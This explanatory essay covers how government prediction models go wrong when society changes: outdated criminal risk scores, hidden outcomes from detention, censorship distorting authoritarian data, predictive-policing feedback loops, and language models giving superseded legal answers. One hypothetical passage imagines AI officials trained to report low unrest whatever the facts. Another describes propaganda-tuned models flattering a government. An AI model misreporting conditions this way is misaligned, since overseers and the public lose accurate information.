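Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 people from a long-running study that began following a representative sample of Chicago children in the mid-1990s. When the study began, the younger cohort were babies and the older cohort, born between 1979 and 1988, were 9, 12 or 15. Illinois criminal records show which participants were arrested between the ages of 17 and 24.

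The team trained models on the older cohort to predict arrest at those ages, then applied the same models to the younger cohort. A simple model used sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. A fuller model used predictors selected from 35 characteristics, including some about the neighbourhood.

To test calibration, the researchers fitted a line through the results:

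actual arrest rate = slope × predicted arrest rate

A slope of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. For the older cohort, the slopes were 0.97 and 0.99. For the younger cohort, they were 0.53 for the simple model and 0.64 for the fuller one. Someone in the younger cohort whom the simple model gave a 40% chance of arrest actually had about a 21% chance. Dividing 1 by the slope gives the ratio of predicted to actual risk, so for this cohort the simple model's predictions were 89% too high and the fuller model's were 56% too high. The table applies the same calculation to the study's other slopes.

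| Younger cohort | Simple model too high by | Fuller model too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 89% | 56% |
| White and other | 122% | 79% |
| Black | 67% | 43% |
| Latino | 104% | 61% |
| Everyone, with arrest at 17 or 18 as a predictor | 67% | 35% |

The predictions were far too high in every racial group. Audits of these scores usually compare one racial group's errors with another's, which can't reveal that everyone's score is inflated. Using criminal history, the main input to most real scores, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

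Adjusting for the general fall in arrests would not have been enough, because the predictors' weights had also changed, which is a relationship shift. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort but a higher risk in the younger one. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor. The individual weights are uncertain because the sample is small, and which ones changed depended on the model, but the overall pattern was unstable.

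It is less clear how far the ranking deteriorated. The team ranked the younger cohort twice, once with a model trained on the older cohort and once with a model trained on the younger cohort. On average, the two lists of the riskiest quarter shared only 53% of their names, compared with 25% for two random lists. The team attributes this to social change, because different types of model trained on the older cohort agreed much better with each other. But those models were all trained on the same people, and two models trained on different small samples would disagree somewhat even if society had not changed. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the simple model and only from 0.730 to 0.712 for the fuller one.

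An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the fall in arrests in roughly equal parts to changes in behaviour and in policing. *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (Sampson, 2026), an essay for Vital City by one of the researchers, reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. Yet leaving drug arrests out of the study gave almost the same results, so a decline in drug policing can't be the whole explanation. Adding census figures on the children's neighbourhoods did not help either.

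Governments could update their models more often, but even prompt updates can leave a model out of date. New York City used a pretrial score from 2003 until 2020 without updating it. However, a model that predicts arrest up to the age of 24 can only learn from people who have already passed that age. When the last members of the older cohort turned 25 in 2013, the younger cohort were already about 17. A government that rebuilt its model that year would still have made roughly the same error as the one in the study. Most real scores predict less far ahead, so they can use more recent data, but the study still found overprediction when it used arrests between 17 and 21 to predict arrest between 22 and 24.

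Montana and colleagues studied ordinary children, most of whom would never receive a risk score from a court. They say researchers should repeat the test on people already in the justice system.

### New Zealand's reoffending score

New Zealand's Department of Corrections found a similar error in RoC*RoI, a score it was using to estimate the chance that a convicted person would be convicted again and sent to prison within five years. According to the department's *Risk of Re-offending*, about 50 of every 100 people with a score of 0.5 should go back to prison in that time. The formula uses around 35 variables, mostly from criminal records, such as age at first conviction and the time between offences. Statisticians developed it in 1995 from the records of people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993, and it came into general use in 2001.

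Early checks were reassuring. The New Zealand Department of Corrections (2000) reported that the link between criminal history and reconviction was "stable over time". The department's *Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* describes a later check of people released or given community sentences in 2003/04, which found an "almost perfect correlation" between scores and outcomes. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because staff had followed these people for at most two years when the result appeared in the 2004/05 annual report, and the score predicts outcomes over five years. As with Google Flu Trends, the correlation could also be high even if every estimate were too high.

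Johnston, the department's head of research, writes in *Assessing risk of re-offending* that the problem became apparent in the 2010s. Among people serving community sentences, predicted and actual imprisonment rates had diverged, especially in the middle of the scale. For every 100 people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the formula predicted that 45 would go to prison within five years, and about half that many did. The department calls a score below 0.3 low risk, so it was classing these people as medium risk when their actual rate put them in the low band. For people leaving prison, the scores stayed accurate into the late 2010s. A check that combined the two groups could have made the error look much smaller.

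Johnston gives two examples of changes. Police pursued drunk drivers more aggressively and the law became harsher, so a drink-driving conviction in 2010 was more likely to lead to another conviction and to prison than one in the 1980s. In October 2007, new community sentences gave courts an alternative to prison for moderately serious offences. The old scores were generally too high, and the gap between prediction and outcome was especially wide for driving offences and burglary. The drink-driving crackdown should have made the scores too low, so the new sentences, or something else that kept people out of prison, seem to have had a larger effect. In both examples, someone who behaved exactly as a person had in 1988 could have a different risk, because the outcome depends on what police and judges do.

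The department retrained the model, though it calls the repair a recalibration. Statisticians kept the same variables but re-estimated the weight of each one, using data on about 40,000 people who had left prison or started a community sentence in 2011. The new formula gives more weight to earlier convictions, their seriousness and how quickly one sentence follows another, and less to driving and drug offences. A reviewer at Canterbury University replicated the results. The department then rescored everyone it was managing and planned individual reviews for people who changed risk band, for example by dropping from 0.75 to 0.65.

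The five-year outcomes for the 2011 group were not complete until 2016. The university's review followed in 2018, and the department was still introducing the new formula in February 2021. The formula's data were therefore about ten years old when it came into use.

Johnston thinks the old scores probably did not cause injustice, because sentencing judges did not see them. At worst, someone on a community sentence had to complete a rehabilitation programme they did not need. That is a fair defence of the department's procedures, though if places were scarce, someone who needed the programme may have missed out. The same error in scores used to decide bail could have put people in jail.

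### When reform makes the old records wrong

New Zealand's community sentencing reform probably helped make the old risk scores too high. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that American bail reform systematically has the same effect. Many courts adopted risk scores as part of a package that also included court reminders and new release rules. If those other measures work, fewer people miss hearings or commit new offences, but the scores are still based on records from the old system. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions".

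The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool built on cases from 300 jurisdictions, shows how a risk score can go wrong unnoticed when society changes. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new offence, and a flag for the risk of violence. For the missed-court score, a pending charge and a past conviction add one point each. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The software then converts the total, which ranges from 0 to 7, to the 1-to-6 scale.

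Text-message reminders can reduce missed hearings by as much as 25%. A reduction that large would lower the share of people with a certain score who miss court from 40% to 30%, so the tool's old figure of 40% would be too high. A defendant's record may also be misleading. A man who forgot two hearings in the year before reminders began still gets four points, although he might have attended both if he had been reminded.

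Some reforms affect only certain defendants. Kentucky's tool treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. The local manager of the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept (2020) that homeless clients return to court when the organisation helps them. If this one person's account is right, the help weakened the link between having no address and missing court for them, so lowering everyone's score by the same amount would not correct the error.

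### What local results show

Cook County, which includes Chicago, looks like a good test. It adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2015. In September 2017, its chief judge ordered judges to impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring defendants back to court and protect the public. The circuit court's *General Order No. 18.8A* also required court reminders starting that December.

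The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compares the Cook County court's results from October 2017 to December 2018 with the data behind the PSA. Among released defendants with the highest score for new crime, 24% faced new charges in Cook County, while 55% were re-arrested in the original data. For those with the violence flag, the figures were about 1% and 7%. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County, prosecutors charged 147 of the 24,504 felony defendants released in those 15 months with a new violent offence.

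These results fit Koepke and Robinson's argument, but they could also have several other explanations. The PSA's developers did not use Cook County data, so the stated risks may have been wrong there from the start. The Appeal compares new charges in one place with new arrests in the other, and not every arrest leads to a charge. The court published its figures in May 2019, when people released the previous December had been free for five months at most. Most "high risk" defendants who were released had to pay at least $2,000 or accept electronic monitoring, which may have prevented some offences. To isolate the effect of the reform, the court would have to compare people with the same score before and after September 2017.

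Old scores can also understate risk. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, studied 7,077 people in and around Portland, Oregon. The share who missed court rose from 14.5% in the lowest-scoring group to about 43% in the two highest, which is above the rates in the assessment's original data. Lowering the scores on the assumption that they were too high would have made them less accurate.

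### Keeping the ranking and correcting the risks

Defenders of these tools reply that the ranking can remain useful when the stated risks are wrong, and some evidence supports this. In Multnomah County, the AUC for missed court appearances was 0.633, which is modest but typical of criminal justice tools, though it was only 0.587 in felony cases. In another Illinois county, Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that new offences rose in fairly even steps with the score. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a study of 164,597 cases in Kentucky, found the tool's accuracy in line with accepted standards and recommended local studies and "ongoing refinement".

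As with the veterans' score, a sound ranking is enough to fill a fixed number of places in a programme, but not to decide whether to jail someone. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) point out in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* that the social cost of crime depends on how much of it people commit, so errors in the level of risk matter most for policy. In Cook County, released defendants with the violence flag were about twice as likely as the others to face a new violent charge, so the flag carried some information, but 99% of those flagged faced no such charge. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, told The Appeal that if a 3% risk of violence would not justify locking up someone who faces no charges, it should not justify locking up a defendant.

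Courts could correct the rates shown beside risk scores by recalibrating. Cook County could replace the 55% beside the highest score with 24%, which would give judges a better idea of what the score means locally. Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of the PSA in Kentucky, recommends that courts recalibrate regularly, but says many don't collect the data. "How many judges you think know their FTA rate?" he asked The Appeal, referring to the rate at which defendants fail to appear. Kentucky's court system claimed in training materials that people with the violence flag were 17 times as likely to commit violence. The study had found a rate of 3% for that group, compared with 1% for defendants overall. The court system called its figure a mistake only after a reporter asked about it.

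A study's data can also be out of date by the time a court gets the results. The McLean County study appeared in September 2025 but covers arrests only up to January 2020. Illinois abolished cash bail on 18 September 2023, according to Champaign County Circuit Court's *Administrative Order 2023-5* (2023). The national association of pretrial agencies recommends checking these tools every two to three years.

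### How detention hides a wrong score

New Zealand could see its error because people on community sentences live outside prison, where police can arrest them again. Errors in pretrial scores are harder to see because the score often influences whether the defendant is free at all, a problem called selective outcomes. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, because guards bring him to it, and can't commit a burglary outside. If his "high risk" score was wrong, his record will never show it.

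Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants a year. A risk tool gives 200 of them a high score, meaning a 50% chance of a new arrest, and the other 800 a low score, meaning a 10% chance. Crime then falls among people with high scores, and their true risk drops to 20%. Judges detain all 200 and release the rest, and police re-arrest 80 of the 800. The tool appears accurate in the court's annual check because the predicted and actual re-arrest rates are both 10%. But 160 of the people in jail would not have been arrested again if released, up from 100 when the score was right. Retraining the tool on that year's outcomes would not help, because the new data include no one with a high score.

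Most courts release some people with high scores, and that creates a different error. Suppose the judge frees 80 of the 200, choosing those with a relative in court willing to look after them, a factor the tool doesn't record. Police re-arrest eight of the 80, or 10%, although 20% of the 200 would be re-arrested if all were released. If the court now recalibrates the high score to 10%, it replaces a figure that was much too high with one that is too low.

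Without further information, the court can only put limits on the true rate. Let s be the share of high scorers whom judges release and r the rate of new arrests among those released. The true rate is s·r if none of the detained would have been arrested if released, and s·r + (1 − s) if all of them would have been. In the example, the limits are 4% and 64%, which are so far apart that they are almost useless.

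The same arithmetic is more informative for Cook County, where more than half of "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. If 60% of those with the top score stayed in jail, the overall rate would reach 55% only if 76% of those jailed would have faced new charges after release. That is hard to believe when the rate among those released was 24%. The original 55% also came only from people whom courts had released. So the PSA probably did overstate risk in Cook County, unless much of the gap comes from counting charges instead of arrests.

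A spokesman for New Jersey's courts suggested that release rates partly explain why rates of re-arrest for violent crimes differ so much between places. New Jersey releases 96% of defendants, and 14% of those released from its highest risk category were re-arrested for violent crimes, a far higher share than elsewhere. Release rates can't be the only reason, because Kentucky releases a smaller share of defendants than Cook County (69% compared with 84%) but had a higher re-arrest rate among people with the violence flag (3% compared with 1%).

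Researchers usually leave detained people out of their studies. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) started with 59,642 cases in New Mexico and ended with 22,387. It excluded 9,901 cases because the defendant had spent no time in the community before the case ended. That was the only option with court records, but it means the study tests the tool only on people whom judges were willing to release. Some of those people had little time to miss court or be rearrested, as 799 were free for less than a week.

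### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Differences between judges can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two economists who study algorithms in the justice system, write that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge releases some people similar to those a strict judge jails.

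Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 200 defendants with a high score and a true risk of 20%.

| | Released | Re-arrested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| Difference | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The lenient judge released 80 more people than the strict judge, and police made 16 more arrests. The arrest rate among those 80 is therefore 20%, well below the 50% the tool still gives. The court could not have learned this from the strict judge's records alone. The lenient judge's results narrow the possible range of the true rate for all 200 people to between 12% and 32%, so the court can rule out 50%.

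The comparison gives no information about the 40 people whom even the lenient judge detained. In this example, 16 of them (40%) would have been arrested again if released, but no record shows this. Assuming that they resemble the 80 in the middle would make the most dangerous group look half as risky as it is.

The method also requires that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus others. If one judge is lenient with young defendants and the other with people who have jobs, the difference between them mixes two groups and the 20% describes neither. The judges must affect new arrests only through their release decisions. If a lenient judge also orders electronic monitoring, defendants may be arrested less often because of the monitoring. Each judge also needs many cases, because with numbers this small, a few more or fewer arrests would change the answer.

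If a state replaces its judges with a single model that detains everyone above the same cutoff score, this source of evidence disappears, because no defendants with similarly high scores are released for comparison. The state would have to vary its decisions deliberately, for instance by using a lottery to release some people just above the cutoff.

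## Data distorted by censorship, fear and the model's own decisions

A court that jails a defendant cannot see what he would have done outside. When a government punishes criticism, it loses information on a larger scale, because people across the country stop writing what they think, and the government's models learn from what people write. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Ronald Wintrobe, who proposed in 1998 that repression can make a ruler less secure by hiding discontent.

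### How fear changes the data

*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of Chinese social media users, found that self-censorship is common. People censored themselves to avoid losing their posts or accounts, or being summoned by the police. They thought the best ways to get past the censors were satire, acronyms and homophones (words that sound like the forbidden one).

A simple calculation shows what this does to a government that reads posts to judge the public mood. Let a be the share of people who are discontented and h the share of those who dare to say so. Assume that the other discontented people stay silent and that everyone who is content posts something friendly. Then

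critical share of posts = a·h / (a·h + 1 − a)

| | Discontented | Of whom speak out | Critical share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a crackdown | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |
| After a crackdown | 40% | 2% | 1.3% |
| In a crisis | 40% | 50% | 25% |

In this example, the crackdown doubles discontent, but the number of critical posts barely changes because people are also more afraid. When the crisis comes, criticism rises nineteenfold although nobody has changed their mind. This is a relationship shift, since the same number of critical posts now corresponds to a different level of discontent. The government can't correct for it without knowing h, and people who are afraid to post may also be afraid to answer a survey honestly.

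### The digital dictator's dilemma

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether repression makes AI worse at censorship. A censorship model learns from examples of forbidden posts, and the more people fear punishment, the fewer such posts they write. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

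Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang had 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score how politically sensitive a post is. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* adds that the posts came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, so users had written fairly freely. Yang could therefore work out which posts the company's model would block, simulate different amounts of self-censorship, and test how well a model trained on the remaining posts would perform.

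Accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell furthest in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped, because a larger dataset still contains no examples of what nobody dares to write. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government does not censor, improved accuracy significantly, but according to Pluralistic the model remained far worse than one trained on the full, uncensored set. Yang repeats the main findings in the later abstract of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Neither abstract gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

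The experiment has other limits. Weibo users in early 2020 had already lived with censorship for years, so even the "free" posts were probably cautious. From these descriptions, the company's model seems to have supplied the answers counted as correct, in which case "accuracy" means agreement with an existing censor. Yang's claims in the abstracts are about censorship, not about how well a ruler understands the public. Pluralistic extends the result to summaries of public opinion, a further step that the calculation above makes plausible.

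People invent new ways to say forbidden things, which is another problem for real censors that deleting posts from a dataset can't reproduce. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes users creating new homophones, puns and cultural references to evade detection. In the "White Paper" protests against China's lockdowns in November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text for a filter to detect.

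Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested a commercial censorship system from a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, so a state could find such a system useful even if it often misjudges individual posts.

### Spirals of delusion

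*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). As Farrell later summarised it, officials falsify any figure that affects their careers, and a model trained on those figures learns the falsehoods. Its biases can then reinforce themselves, and an autocracy has far fewer open critics to point them out than a democracy does.

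Farrell calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and welcomes Yang's work as proper evidence for a similar claim. Yang's work supports the essay's argument about missing data, but it doesn't test whether rulers believe the models' output or whether mistakes grow over time.

Some evidence suggests that officials can corrupt a digital system as easily as a paper one. During the pandemic, Chinese apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that controlled where they could go. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who used those codes to track infections would have counted the depositors as health risks. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to underreport incidents when leaders demand stability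 and to exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance.

Propaganda can distort a model too. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that closely matched articles the state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. The team then gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

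A ministry that asked such a model how citizens regard the government might therefore get answers that repeat its own press releases. This is an inference, since none of the team's six studies covers how governments use the answers. The comparison across 37 countries found more flattering answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but this finding is correlational.

### What surveillance can tell a ruler

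The historian Yuval Harari took the opposite view in 2018. Twentieth-century dictatorships were bad at processing information in one place, but he argued that AI could turn this weakness into an advantage. Camera footage, payment records and phone locations reach the capital without passing through a local official who might play down a riot to protect his career.

Censorship also doesn't have to silence everyone. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that the Chinese state has largely escaped the dilemma by using the internet to monitor citizens while preventing them from organising protests on it. If people can complain about a corrupt mayor but can't call a march, the government still learns about the corruption. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments also set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read.

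The best quantitative evidence on this side is *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined Chinese procurement contracts with records of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This shows that the technology helps rulers keep control, not that it helps them understand people. If cameras keep discontented people at home, rulers have fewer protests to learn from.

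Behaviour is harder to fake than opinion. A hungry family can praise the harvest online, but it still buys less food, and a model that tracks shop sales could detect the drop without asking anyone. Sales figures won't show whom the family blames, however, and they become less reliable if people learn that the government acts on them. Anastasopoulos and Lian make this point when they describe citizens leaving their phones at home.

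Finding unknown opponents is harder still. Anastasopoulos and Lian take a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others, so only about 0.1% of the people it flags are real threats. They say no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but a lower error rate would. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would flag about ten, and around half of all those flagged would be real threats. AI investigators could also check 10,000 alerts much more cheaply than police officers can. The more lasting obstacle is that opponents change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so the police can't be sure that last year's error rate still holds.

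PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that the 2022 protest movement grew for months despite heavy censorship and monitoring. Surveillance clearly failed to prevent the protests, but they are weaker evidence against surveillance than they seem, because the leaders may have known that people were angry and kept the lockdowns anyway.

Surveillance probably gives a ruler a better picture than fearful officials would of where people are, what they buy and whether a crowd is forming. It is a poor guide to what people would say or do if they were less afraid, and the available evidence suggests that, in a crisis, models predict this worst.

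### Predictions that change what they predict

Even when no one is afraid, a government's decisions can distort its data by changing the outcomes it later records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if using it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In a related case, Google may have altered the searches its flu model counted by changing its search suggestions.

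Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for a model's weights, D(θ) for the cases that arise while that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

In words, no other model would have a smaller average error on the data that θ* produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a stable model if the error function is suitably smooth and curved, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

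A stable model can still be bad for people. Suppose a job centre offers a training course to claimants in a town only if its model predicts that at least half of them will find work within six months. 60% find work if the course is offered, and 30% if it isn't. If the model predicts 60%, the centre offers the course and 60% find work. If it predicts 30%, the centre doesn't offer the course and 30% find work. Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated, but half as many people find work under the pessimistic one. Retraining that model every month wouldn't change its prediction, because the new records include nobody who took the course.

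Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest average error once its effect on the data is taken into account. In the job centre's case, this is the pessimistic model. If error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a job, 0 for none), a correct prediction of rate p has an average error of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.21 at 30%. Outcomes in this town are therefore easier to predict when unemployed people don't get the course, so an office that judged its model only by prediction error would prefer to withhold it.

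### The patrol loop

Predictive policing is the standard example of a model whose decisions affect the data it learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) represents the software as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. The software draws a ball and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour, which makes it more likely to send officers there again.

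Suppose a police department makes 1,000 patrols a year and divides them between Northside and Southside in proportion to the offences that patrols found the year before. A patrol has a 10% chance of finding an offence in either district, but last year's records happen to show 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside. The department sends 600 patrols to Northside and 400 to Southside, and they find 60 and 40 offences. A forecast that repeats the previous year's totals is therefore right every year, although the two districts are identical.

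Now suppose there is a small real difference, so that a patrol finds an offence 12% of the time in Northside and 10% in Southside. The department starts with 500 patrols in each.

| Year | Patrols in Northside | Patrols in Southside | Offences found in Northside | Offences found in Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 545 | 455 | 65 | 45 |
| 5 | 675 | 325 | 81 | 33 |
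| 10 | 838 | 162 | 101 | 16 |
| 20 | 970 | 30 | 116 | 3 |

Every year the ratio of Northside to Southside patrols grows by a factor of 1.2. If patrols were split evenly, Northside would have about 55% of the recorded offences, but by year 20 it has 97%. The total number of offences found rises from 110 to 119, so the software appears to be improving by the department's own statistics. The urn model keeps its old records, which slows the process, but Ensign and colleagues proved that it also ends with nearly all patrols in the neighbourhood with the higher rate, however small the difference.

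The department could break the loop by counting offences per patrol. In year 20, three offences in 30 patrols is still 10%. Ensign and colleagues propose another correction, which discards more of the offences found in heavily patrolled areas. This correction works only while some officers still visit both districts. They also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. That effect would presumably shrink where people are afraid to call the police.

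The effect is easier to demonstrate in a simulation than in real policing. Pluralistic describes a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran a leading policing algorithm on Oakland's drug arrests from 2010. The algorithm directed police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, while figures based on a national health survey showed drug use across the whole city. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers following this advice and added the new arrests to the data, the algorithm favoured the neighbourhood even more strongly. They needed the survey for comparison because the arrest data alone would have matched the algorithm's advice.

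### When the rulers have replaced their officials

No government has yet replaced most of its officials with AI, so we can only infer from cases like these what would happen if one did. Suppose a small group seizes power and hands the work of tax inspectors, police, judges and statisticians to AI systems.

When human officials hide a bad harvest, it is usually to protect their careers. Software has no career, so this source of error might shrink. But if the rulers train or select their systems to report low unrest, the systems may do so whether or not there is unrest. Citizens would have at least as much reason as before to hide their views. The job centre and patrol loops would continue unchanged, and fewer people would be in a position to notice that the town never gets a training course.

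Rulers who automate enforcement would also lose the information they get from disobedience. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI surveillance still leaves autocrats dependent on enforcers, who can shirk or defect. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, quotes a warning that AI-enabled autocracies would not have this limit. When police refuse to clear a market, they protect the stallholders and also show the government that its order was worse than it thought, which it would not learn from an automated force that always complies.

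Which other records survive would depend largely on whether they help the rulers or threaten them.

| Record | What it can reveal | What the rulers would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Free statistics and independent surveys | Whether official figures are true | Stop publishing them, perhaps collect some in secret |
| Courts and appeals | Wrong decisions about individuals | Close them to challenges against the state, perhaps keep them for business disputes |
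| Press and open social media | Local failures missing from official data | Suppress or censor them |
| Field staff | Conditions that no form records | Replace most of them |
| Tax receipts, food stocks and electricity use | Whether the economy can support the state | Keep them |
| Deaths and hospital admissions | Epidemics that could reach the rulers or their workers | Keep them, at least in important places |
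| Secret polls and petitions | Some discontent | Keep them, though fear distorts the answers |

Some evidence would also survive abroad, including satellite images, other countries' own trade figures and emigrants' posts. Yang's result with Twitter suggests that such sources can help, and Farrell describes authoritarian governments as having a hidden dependency on the more accurate information that freer countries produce. However, emigrants are not a fair sample of the people at home, and they know less about a particular village the longer they have been away.

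A record that the rulers keep can still become unreliable. Outsiders spotted Google's flu error because they could compare two public data series. If the death count is secret, only the state's own systems can check it, and systems built from the same model or the same past records may make the same mistake.

The rulers may not suffer for these errors. One reader replied to Farrell that China's government has been in power since 1949 and doesn't need especially good data on what its subjects think. A group with automated police might need such data even less. If its pension model wrongly cut off old people in a remote province, tax receipts would hardly change and there would be no protests in the capital. The resulting deaths might appear in hospital figures, but only if the province still had a hospital and the rulers had a reason to look.

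## Language models in government offices when laws and facts change

Governments have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about benefits, taxes and visas. A language model can write an answer to almost any question, whereas a risk score gives an office only one kind of number. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text that ends on a certain date, called the training cutoff, but laws and benefit rates keep changing after that date.

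An AI model's knowledge can be out of date even when the product is new. Harvey's *April 2025* (2025), a release note from a supplier of legal AI, announces an upgrade that moved its assistant's knowledge cutoff from October 2023 to June 2024, ten months before the release.

An office can correct an outdated risk score only by changing the model, but it can also correct a language model's answers by supplying current documents. In this method, called retrieval, search software finds relevant passages, such as this year's benefit rates, and passes them to the model along with the question. But the old rule is still in the model's weights and can contradict the new passages. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a "context-memory conflict". An answer based on the old rule can be as fluent and confident as one based on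 the new passages, so a reader may have no way to tell them apart.

### A benefit rule that changes on a set date

A Thai woman with social insurance died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused the claim because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 version of the same section adds siblings and grandparents when there is no closer heir. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses this case to show how the date matters.

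Suppose another country makes the same change for deaths on or after 1 January 2027. In February, two women each ask the benefit office's chatbot whether they can claim for a sister who died. One sister died in December and the other in January. The chatbot's training data ends in June 2026.

| What the chatbot uses | Death in December 2026 (correct answer: no) | Death in January 2027 (correct answer: yes) |
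|---|---|---|
| Its memory | No | No (wrong) |
| Only the text in force in February 2027 | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| The text in force on the date of death | No | Yes |

Giving the software current documents corrects its answer to the second woman but makes its answer to the first wrong, unless those documents also give the old rule and the date it ended. To answer both correctly, the software needs the date of the death and must keep the old text.

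Suppose a reform makes siblings eligible for a benefit, and they make 2% of claims. A chatbot that still uses the old rule but gets everything else right will answer 98% of new cases correctly. All its errors will affect the people the reform was meant to help. A sibling who is wrongly told "no" has little reason to doubt the answer, because it was correct a few weeks earlier.

### What models answer from memory

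Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested whether AI models apply the right version of German law. They used an AI model to write 697 questions whose answers depend on which version of a law applies, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 concern rules that changed after the training data ended for the two models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email, which has been valid only since 1 January 2025.

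Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions and Claude on 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. The models probably did worse because the old rule points to the wrong answer. The instructions gave them a sentence to use when they lacked enough information, which Claude used 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never used.

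In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked newer models for 880 figures in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and student support, each as of a stated date. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.7% right. Another 6.5% of its answers were figures from an earlier version of the rule. The other 46.4% were wrong in other ways, and most of those figures appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history. The model's poor memory for exact amounts was a much bigger problem than outdated knowledge.

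The test also shows that a newer model may answer where an older one usefully did not. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have the same stated cutoff, and 36 of the rules changed after it. Opus 4.5 gave no usable figure for 30 of these rules, a count that includes refusals, while Opus 4.6 gave a usable figure for 35. An office that switched from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have received complete answers far more often, but many would have been outdated.

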